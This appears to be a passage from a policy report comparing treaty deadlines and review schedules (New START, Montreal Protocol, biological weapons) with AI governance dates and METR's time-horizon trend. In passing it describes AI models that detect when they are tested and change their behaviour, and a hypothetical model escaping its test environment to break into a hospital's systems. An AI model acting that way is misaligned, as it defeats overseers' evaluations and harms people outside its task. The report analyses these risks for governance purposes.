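Some American officials had prepared for the date. A law passed in July 2025 provided $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that the Navy had closed to comply with the treaty, and the work could begin after 1 March 2026. Finke worries that AI developers would also use the last months of a fixed-term limit to prepare for its end. They could probably move faster than the Navy. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that adding warheads across the American submarine fleet would take many months, because each submarine has to return to port, but a company that already owned enough chips could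 begin a larger training run on the day a cap expired.

### After February 2026

Russia's position shifted around the time the treaty expired. On 4 February, its foreign ministry said the parties were "no longer bound by any obligations" under the treaty, according to an Associated Press story in The Republic. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament a week later that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did.

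In Abu Dhabi, officials from the two countries also discussed a six-month informal arrangement. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told reporters that both sides saw the need to start negotiations "as soon as possible", according to RFE/RL. They set no date. In late September Peskov complained that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). In November Russia and its allies publicly regretted that nobody had taken up Putin's offer, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

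The main obstacle was disagreement over what a new treaty should cover. The American government wanted to include China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons, which New START had left out. China refused to join disarmament talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Koremenos's model of fixed terms does not account for a third country's growth changing what one party wants from the deal.

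The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no time frame, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Their statement contained no steps towards limiting their arsenals. However, the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi Jinping left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. This may mean that China's position is softening.

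As of early December 2026, the United States and Russia have no binding limits on their long-range nuclear weapons and have announced no negotiations on a replacement. Russia's promise of restraint depends on American conduct, and neither country has to share data that would let the other check. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both could nearly double their deployed arsenals by loading every available warhead, but considers that highly unlikely.

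### What happens if nobody acts

The three agreements gave their dates very different jobs.

| | Montreal Protocol | Iran deal | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the date does | Requires experts to report | Eases restrictions, unless an inspectors' finding does so earlier | Ends the limits |
| If governments do nothing | The current limits and deadlines stay | The restrictions ease or end | The limits end |
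| How they can prevent that | By agreeing on an adjustment | By using snapback before the end date | By agreeing on the single extension |
| What happened | Repeated tightening | Sanctions returned twenty days before the end date | One extension, then expiry |

The cases differ in too many other ways to show that reviews with the power to adjust limits work and expiry dates fail. The ozone treaty dealt with replaceable chemicals, while the Iran deal involved governments that had been hostile for decades. New START's second deadline came during a war in Europe. An adjustment procedure would not have made Washington and Moscow agree in 2026, though it might have given them a way to cover shorter-range weapons earlier, when relations were better.

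Comparing two dates within the same agreement removes some of these differences. New START had the same two parties and the same limits in 2021 and 2026. In 2021 a new president wanted to keep the limits and could use an extension already in the text. By 2026 the treaty allowed no further extension, and the president wanted a different treaty. Either change might have been enough to end the limits, and we cannot tell from two dates which mattered more. The members of Finke's proposed AI agreement, which also provides for a single extension, could face the same problem in year seven.

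## Dates that AI diplomacy has set itself since 2023

Governments have not signed a treaty that limits advanced AI, so AI diplomacy has no expiry date like New START's. But since 2023 governments, companies and campaigners have named many dates for meetings, publications and agreements. Most of those dates have passed, so it is possible to check what had happened by each one and whether anyone's conduct changed.

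### Four summits in twenty-seven months

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain also announced that South Korea would co-host a smaller summit within six months and that France would host a full one after a year.

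The Seoul summit opened on 21 May 2024, about three weeks after the six-month mark, and the Paris summit on 10 February 2025, three months after the anniversary. India held the fourth summit in February 2026, and Switzerland plans to host the next in Geneva in 2027. No treaty requires these meetings and no permanent secretariat organises them. They continue partly because each host wants a successful event.

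The same arrangement lets each host choose the subject. Britain's event was the AI Safety Summit, France's the AI Action Summit and India's the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. About 60 countries signed a declaration there on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the text was vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. India then concentrated on spreading AI's benefits, especially to poorer countries. About 90 governments and international organisations, including the United States, endorsed its declaration.

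Support for the declarations roughly tripled between Bletchley Park and New Delhi as their content on dangerous AI shrank. This resembles the trade-off in Harstad's model of climate pledges, where modest commitments attract more members. The shift is also defensible, because most countries were not represented at Bletchley Park, and a government whose citizens have little access to AI has good reason to put other subjects first. But a larger membership does little to restrain frontier AI if the few countries that build it promise nothing more.

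The gap between summits has grown from six and a half months to a year, although AI development has not slowed. Some of the most useful work had no summit deadline. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the first summit, and in late 2024 the institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

### The frameworks that companies owed by Paris

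The summits' clearest deadline applied to companies. At Seoul, 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

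METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the summit. The eight companies without one were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese developers Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

Twelve of the 20 companies met their deadline, a much higher share than the 15 of 195 parties that submitted climate pledges on time in the same month. The companies' task was easier, since a company can write a framework without consulting a parliament. Three of the twelve also had a head start, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023 and Google DeepMind had published its first one days before the Seoul summit.

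That leaves nine new frameworks, and their timing suggests that the deadline prompted several of them. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the week before the Paris summit or as it opened. Some of these companies might have written a framework eventually, but the rush is hard to explain without the deadline.

The contents were weaker. In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or say which abilities would make them stop developing a model. SaferAI calculated that a company could reach 52% by copying the best practice already present in its rivals' frameworks, so the scores are not low only because the criteria are demanding for a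 young industry.

xAI came closest to hollow compliance. It published a draft on the opening day of the Paris summit, but the draft applied only to unspecified future models. xAI said it would revise the document within three months. It missed that date in May 2025 and published the new version in August. A reviewer who counted documents in February would have recorded xAI as on time.

Publishing a framework does not guarantee that a company will keep its other promises. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and published details of the safety testing only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google, which had described the early release as experimental, replied that it was honouring them. The commitments required openness about testing but set no deadline for publishing the results, so neither side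 could point to a missed date.

Governments did worse than the companies. At Seoul, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks, with proposals to be discussed before the Paris summit. The Paris declaration contained no thresholds. Because the text was meant to be joint, nobody could say which of the 27 countries had failed to deliver it, in the way that campaigners could list companies that published nothing.

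The frameworks also gave lawmakers a model. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risks and to follow them. The Seoul deadline was not the only reason, because some companies had begun earlier, but a practice is easier to legislate for once most of the industry has publicly accepted it.

### A panel and a dialogue at the United Nations

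The UN has a firmer calendar. In September 2024 its members called for an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They took eleven months to agree on how both would work. A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 created a panel of 40 experts and scheduled the dialogue's first two sessions for July 2026 in Geneva and 2027 in New York.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against the appointments, which it could have blocked if the Assembly had required consensus, as NPT review conferences do. The panel then had less than five months before the Geneva session, where it was supposed to present its findings.

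The resolution calls for an annual summary report from the panel. The report may be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. The panel's mandate excludes military AI. The Geneva session had similarly modest terms. Ministers and other participants were to exchange views, and the two co-chairs were to produce a summary. Governments put off seeking common positions until 2027, when they review the wider digital agreement that led to the dialogue.

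These dates are easy to keep because none of them is a deadline for accepting a limit. The organisers also scheduled the Geneva session alongside AI for Good, a yearly UN conference that already brought officials and companies to the city. A government could meet all its obligations by attending every session, without changing how it develops or uses AI.

The panel could still prove useful. The UN put the panel's yearly report and the dialogue in the same resolution, which avoided the timing problem that threatens the Paris Agreement's second stocktake. But the United States, which has the leading AI companies, opposed the panel and has little reason to act on its findings. China's foreign ministry, by contrast, said in September 2026 that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental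 dialogue* (2026).

### Red lines by the end of 2026

On 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. A red line is a use or behaviour that no country would permit. The signatories' examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and allowing AI systems to copy themselves without human control. They wanted an agreement that governments could apply in practice, with strong enforcement.

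With less than four weeks left, governments have no such agreement. The American position has hardly changed since the call. Two days after the call, a White House adviser told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that President Trump again opposed global regulation of AI at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026.

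The red lines call shows that a deadline can have little effect when it is set by people who do not have to meet it. Its signatories set a deadline of the end of 2026 for a negotiation that had not begun, and governments face no consequences for missing it. The 1996 deadline for a nuclear test ban worked because negotiations had already started and the negotiators' own governments had accepted the date.

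Campaigners have some reason to set such dates anyway. The deadline in this call for red lines gives journalists an occasion to ask governments why they have not acted, whereas a call for red lines "soon" would give governments no date to miss. The closest result so far is an understanding between the United States and China about military uses of AI, which came from separate talks.

### The November round between Washington and Beijing

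American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

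In May 2026 Xi and Trump agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Its first session took place in September, during the eighth round of US-China trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

Expectations for the leaders' meeting in Washington that month were low. According to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), Trump said on 24 September that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is". Yet on 26 September the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before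 the summit. The summit date probably helped the officials finish, much as an approaching deadline helps players in bargaining experiments reach a deal.

The governments also set a date for the next round. The White House announced a meeting "by November", and the Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), put it in November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government had named a day by 17 November.

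American officials gave different impressions of how far the work had gone. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 10 November that there had been technical-level conversations but the United States had nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). At about the same time, Bessent described a dialogue in Shenzhen at which the two countries would share methods of testing AI and set up the alert channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

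Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. They also had trade, farm exports, Taiwan and Iran to discuss. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent announced a more specific understanding that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

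The Chinese account is vaguer. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, but the account omits the military understanding, a round of the AI dialogue and the incident channel. The full text is in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. Without a joint document, it is unclear whether Xi accepted a rule about military operations or repeated a principle that China already supported.

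By early December neither government had publicly confirmed a separate November round or a working incident channel. Officials may have met privately, since Rubio had already mentioned technical talks. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the planned round as a dialogue specifically about AI, so part of a one-hour meeting between presidents is a poor substitute, though either government could argue that it was the November exchange. The Paris Agreement's compliance committee had a similar argument over what counted as a new pledge. The two governments could have avoided such an argument by naming a day, a place and the officials who would attend.

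The same leaders also set up a Board of Trade to discuss tariffs. It held its first meeting by video on 13 November, as China's commerce ministry publicly confirmed (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The board had a concrete task, choosing about $30 billion of goods on each side for lower tariffs. Trade talks also have a deadline, because the truce in the two countries' trade war expires on 10 January 2027. Exporters in both countries could face higher tariffs if the truce lapses, whereas nothing would change immediately if the AI dialogue lapsed.

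At a Brookings event in October, two American experts had named modest goals for the November round. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted the governments to turn it into a structured, continuing dialogue and find a way to communicate about AI incidents that cross borders. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought both goals were feasible, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Neither result is visible yet. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was more sceptical at the same event. He doubted that arms control was a suitable model at this stage, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need.

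The incident channel has problems that a date could not solve. EconoTimes notes that the governments have not said who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning. For example, an American model might escape its test environment and break into a Chinese hospital's computers. If Washington considered the incident minor and sent no warning, Beijing might take the break-in for a deliberate attack. Besides setting a date, the two governments could agree on a list of reportable incidents and run drills as conditions for opening the channel.

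The United States and China have not visibly softened their conduct outside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. A ban on launching major military operations without a human would be important if both armed forces followed it, but neither government has offered the other a way to check that it is complying. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could set a new date for the AI dialogue or let the November one lapse.

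### What happened to the dates in Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act shows how dates fare when they are binding law. It took effect on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to apply in stages:

- from 2 February 2025, bans on certain uses, such as scoring people by their social behaviour
- from 2 August 2025, duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots
- from 2 August 2026, rules for "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, policing and education
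- from 2 August 2027, rules for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices and lifts

These triggers depend only on the date. A government or company that wanted a delay would have to persuade lawmakers to change the law.

The first two dates held, though some preparations were late. A code of practice explaining how developers of general-purpose AI could comply was due on 2 May 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July, which left companies about three weeks to prepare. More than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause or grace period.

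Most leading Western developers signed the code, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety. That chapter requires the makers of the most capable models to write a safety framework and keep to it. Mistral, which had no framework in METR's count after the Paris summit, also signed. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers a year later, in August 2026. Companies are less free to ignore the Commission than a summit, because it can fine them and regulates a market of 450 million people.

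The high-risk dates did not hold. Companies were supposed to rely on technical standards that spell out, for example, how to test a hiring system for errors and bias. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish these by April 2025, but the work slipped well into 2026. Companies could have complied without the standards, because following a standard only creates a presumption that they have met the law. But they would have had to guess what a regulator would accept, then perhaps redo the work.

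In November 2025, four months after its spokesman had ruled out a pause, the Commission proposed combining a conditional start with fixed deadlines. The rules for high-risk uses would apply six months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and the rules for products twelve months after. Even without that confirmation, the two sets of rules would apply by 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

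This design addresses the problem of late inspection tools in the invented pact, since it allows time for the tools to be finished but sets a limit on the delay. Lawmakers rejected the flexible part and kept only the two final dates. Companies and national regulators wanted to know when to be ready, and a confirmation from Brussels could have started the countdown to compliance at short notice. The change means that protection will not begin earlier if the standards arrive quickly. It also removes a decision that companies could have lobbied the Commission to delay.

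Critics objected that the postponement rewards those who were slow. A company that spent money to be ready for August 2026 gained nothing over a competitor that waited, and may decide to wait next time. Supporters replied that enforcing rules without agreed tests would have produced paperwork of uncertain value. Both points are reasonable. The EU might have avoided this choice by treating the standards bodies' 2025 deadline as the first real test of the timetable, when there was still more than a year to add staff or write temporary guidance.

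Even so, the binding dates forced the EU to make its delay public. The Commission had to propose a new law, and the Parliament and member states had to agree on it before the old date arrived. The United States and China, by contrast, could let their November round pass without saying anything publicly.

| Promise | Date | What existed on the date | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summits after Bletchley Park | May and November 2024 | Nothing yet; Seoul met three weeks late and Paris three months late | Governments kept meeting, but safety lost its central place |
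| Company safety frameworks | February 2025 | About 12 of 20 | Several companies wrote their first framework; most set few firm limits |
| Governments' proposals on risk thresholds | February 2025 | No thresholds in the Paris declaration | None visible |
| xAI's revised framework | May 2025 | Nothing; published in August | A fuller framework, three months late |
| First UN Global Dialogue | July 2026 | A 40-member scientific panel and a session in Geneva | None required |
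| International red lines | End of 2026 | No agreement by early December | None visible |
| US-China AI dialogue, next round | November 2026 | Leaders' talks in Shenzhen; no separate round publicly confirmed | A reported understanding on military AI, with no means of checking it |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | May 2025 | Drafts only; published in July | Most leading Western developers signed |
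| EU duties for general-purpose AI | August 2025 | In force on time | Developers took on legal duties, with fines possible a year later |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 | Companies gained 16 more months |

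## How much AI changes between two scheduled reviews

AI developers release stronger models every few months, so a missed date or a long gap between reviews matters more than in a treaty on warheads. The non-profit METR tracks this progress by measuring models' time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that they complete with a 50% success rate).

When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure in March 2025, the best model had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

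### What the doubling time implies

If time horizons double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. The table applies this formula to several gaps between reviews, starting from a time horizon of 27 hours and counting 2,000 hours as a working year. The last column uses a doubling time of seven months, METR's 2025 estimate for the period since 2019.

| Gap between reviews | Growth if d = 3.6 | 27 hours becomes | Growth if d = 7 |
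|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3 times | 2 working weeks | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 7 working weeks | 3.3 times |
| 3 years | 1,000 times | 14 working years | 35 times |
| 5 years | 100,000 times | 1,400 working years | 380 times |

The bottom rows are not forecasts. Nobody could time a person on a task that takes 1,400 years, so the measure would become unusable long before the end of a five-year cycle, and delegates would need a new one.

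The choice of trend also matters a great deal when setting dates in an agreement. The invented pact at the start of this report defined dangerous AI as AI with a time horizon of one working year, with an expected arrival in month 30. One working year is about 6.2 doublings from 27 hours, which would take 22 months at the recent rate and 43 months at the older rate.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the results depend on METR's estimates of human working time, which sometimes rest on a few attempts or on a guess. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. That error matters less for a treaty's schedule than an error in the doubling time. At the recent rate, time horizons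 grow 2.3-fold in a little over four months, so models would reach the danger level about four months earlier or later than expected. A 10% error in the doubling time compounds, and over three years it would turn an expected 1,000-fold growth into anything from about 550-fold to 2,200-fold.

Even specialists struggle to predict the figures a few months ahead. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, compared with five for one released two and a half months earlier. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, though it comes from different tasks.

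### A longer time horizon is not a proportional rise in danger

METR's trend covers tasks that a computer can grade. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress has accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. METR's latest tests also included tasks that need more judgement, and the models did worse on them. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

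Everyday work may lag further behind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. An extrapolation of METR's trend implied that the best models of September 2026 could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about twelve minutes for its internal work. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the gap was still 33 times. This comparison is a good reason not to read 27 hours as "three days of any job", but it is weaker evidence about how fast a model might become dangerous at something narrow, such as breaking into computers.

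Equal proportional increases in time horizon can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Danger need not rise in proportion to measured ability either. A model that can write ten times as much code isn't ten times as likely to help someone make a biological weapon, which also takes materials and laboratory skill. But a small improvement could matter a great deal if it were the last one a model needed to escape its developer's control.

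AI progress could also speed up. METR studied AI research at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR thinks AI systems doing research probably account for most of this acceleration. If the acceleration continues, a review interval that suits AI when the agreement is signed will be too long by the first conference.

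### Reviewers who shortened their own schedules

More than 100 experts write the International AI Safety Report, with the backing of over 30 countries and international organisations. It began as a yearly publication in January 2025. By autumn its leaders had decided that a year between editions was too long, and they added shorter "Key Updates". AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) dates the two updates to 15 October and 25 November. The next full edition followed in February 2026, so governments received four assessments in about a year.

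Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* what had changed before the report's first update. The best systems' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. Their time horizon had risen from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August. Most of these gains came from new techniques and did not require larger training runs. A treaty conference that year that checked only whether countries had kept to a cap on training compute could have found full compliance and missed most of these gains.

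The writers could speed up because they did not need any government's vote to publish a short update. The timing was harder for the UN's scientific panel, whose first report had to serve a particular meeting. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel released it on 1 July, days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The panel warned that clear evidence about AI may come too late to act on. Delegates had less than a week to absorb the findings, which would have been a serious problem if they had been there to set a limit.

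Companies set themselves intervals of months. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy required a new assessment when a model had the equivalent of four times more training compute than the last one assessed, or when six months of other improvements had built up. The February 2026 version commits the company to a risk report every three to six months. At METR's rate, time horizons would grow between 1.8-fold and 3-fold between reports.

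Regulators have chosen similar periods. The EU's code of practice generally asks signatories to update the safety report on their most capable models at least every six months and to reassess their whole framework every year. California's law requires large developers to send the state, every three months, a summary of the risks from models they use internally, unless they specify another reasonable schedule.

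These intervals suit AI better than a treaty's three or five years, but companies also have an easier task. A company can write a risk report alone, whereas two governments reviewing a cap would have to agree on what the evidence meant and on a new number.

### The treaty that reviews biology every five years

The closest precedent for reviewing a fast-moving science is the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It called for a conference after five years that would take new scientific developments into account. The members have met about every five years since, most recently in 2022.

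Biology has kept advancing between review conferences of the Biological Weapons Convention. The seventh conference ended in December 2011. Six months later, researchers published the method that turned CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, into a cheap and precise tool for editing genes. By the next conference, in November 2016, laboratories around the world were using it.

The members have tried to follow science more closely between conferences. From 2012 to 2015 they discussed it at their yearly meetings, as one item among several, and from 2018 they held a separate yearly meeting of experts. Neither kind of meeting could take decisions. In 2022 the members agreed in principle to develop a permanent mechanism for scientific review and created a working group to design it and other ways to strengthen the treaty.

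The working group had to decide whether the scientific body would be a small panel of chosen experts, which could work quickly, or a forum open to every member, which would be more representative but slower. In December 2024, a package that included the body failed to win consensus. At the start of 2026, more than half a century after taking effect, the treaty still had no such body. The working group's mandate allows it to meet until the end of 2026, and the next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

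The Chemical Weapons Convention avoided this struggle because it required the Director-General to set up a scientific advisory board. An AI agreement could include a similar requirement. Adding an expert body later would give every member that fears its findings a chance to block it.

Slow reviews have probably done less damage to the biological treaty than they would do to an AI agreement. The treaty bans any biological agent that has no peaceful justification, whatever method produced it, so it already covered weapons made with CRISPR when CRISPR was invented. A fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, by contrast, would allow more capable AI as algorithms improved. The treaty also has no inspectors, so its reviewers have no inspection rules to update.

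### Meeting more often

The simplest remedy is to hold reviews more often. To keep time horizons from more than doubling between reviews, governments would have to meet every 3.6 months. With yearly reviews, time horizons could grow tenfold between meetings, far less than the thousandfold growth implied by the three-year conference in the MIRI draft. Under the square-root formula for the best interval, moving from five years to one makes sense if AI makes terms outdated 25 times as fast, which is plausible for a fixed cap.

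But more meetings don't necessarily produce more decisions. NPT members already meet in four years out of five, and the preparatory sessions usually end without recommendations. Also, if an expert panel needs six months to write its report and governments need three to study it, full review conferences can't practically happen much more than once a year. Short technical updates could come more often, as they did in 2025.

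### Calling a session when a model passes a test

Governments could instead keep a slow regular schedule and also agree to meet whenever a model reaches a set level of capability. This gives diplomats a meeting when there is something to discuss, but both sides have to accept the measurement that triggers it. METR's 12-hour estimate for the model that surprised Cotra had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a treaty had required a session at 20 hours, one government could have argued that the model was well short of that threshold, and another that it might have passed it long ago.

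The parties could settle this by naming one evaluator to publish the official number. They could also set the threshold low and accept some false alarms, since crossing it would only lead to a meeting. A harder problem is that METR's 27-hour figure covers public models, while the most capable model may be used inside a company for months before release. Bengio and colleagues add that some models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. The evaluator would therefore need access to unreleased models and would have to run several kinds of test.

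Emergency meetings can take a long time to arrange, even when nobody disputes the emergency. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, the members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety agreed within weeks to hold an extraordinary meeting. It took place in August 2012, 17 months after the accident.

A pause could give the session more time. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next frontier model by six weeks, to January, and has asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to build their successors. At METR's rate, time horizons grow by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 over 60 to 90 days. Two governments could use such a wait to meet and decide, if the text specified what would happen the day after the wait ended. If development simply resumed,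 the faster government would have little reason to agree to anything during the wait.

### Letting a standing body change the limits

The third option is to let a permanent body adjust limits without waiting for a conference, as the technical body in the MIRI draft could. Scher and colleagues also require only a small number of governments to approve a change, because a larger group would respond more slowly.

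| Precedent | Time taken | Growth in time horizons over that period |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment, from proposal to effect | At least a year | 10 times |
| Extraordinary meeting after Fukushima | 17 months | 26 times |
| Adding Novichok nerve agents to the chemical weapons lists | 27 months | 180 times |
| Biological weapons review cycle | 5 years | 100,000 times |

The Novichok case began with a poisoning in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Using the agents as weapons was already illegal, but they were missing from the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, which determine what countries must declare and inspectors may check. Members added them through a simplified procedure in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. That was fast for a treaty with more than 190 members, though two governments could move faster. Even the ozone treaty's adjustments, the quickest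 of these procedures, would leave an AI limit a year out of date.

International shipping has a different shortcut. Technical changes to its main safety treaty take effect automatically unless more than a third of the members, or members with half the world's merchant tonnage, object within a set period of at least a year. An AI agreement could use the same rule with a period of thirty days. If it had only two decisive members, either could still veto a change, but would have to do so openly.

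### The case against constant review

Only a few officials in any government understand both arms control and AI. If they spend every month preparing for the next session, they have less time to check whether the other side is keeping its promises. This workload would be hardest on small countries, many of which were late with their climate pledges because they struggled to produce even one document every five years. Every session also gives a government that regrets the deal another chance to reopen it.

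Companies plan chip purchases and data centres years ahead. A cap that could fall tenfold at any meeting would make those plans risky, and the companies' lobbyists would tell legislators not to ratify it. European lawmakers rejected flexible start dates for the AI Act's high-risk rules for much the same reason.

The objection about predictability is weaker than it looks, because a fixed cap is predictable only in FLOP. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the capabilities it permits will keep rising, and nobody knows in advance how far. The objection about exhaustion is stronger, but it applies most to reopening the whole agreement at every review. Governments could do that only at a conference every few years and let the technical body move the cap within a range they had already approved, say between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, so that companies would know the lowest the cap could go when they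 ordered their chips.

Negotiators could also write the change into the text. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that fell threefold every year would reach about 3.7 × 10²² after three years without a meeting, and everyone could plan for it. But the formula could be wrong. If a ban on research slowed the improvement in algorithms, the falling cap would prohibit models that had been safe the year before, and a government that wanted to stop the reductions would need its rival's consent.
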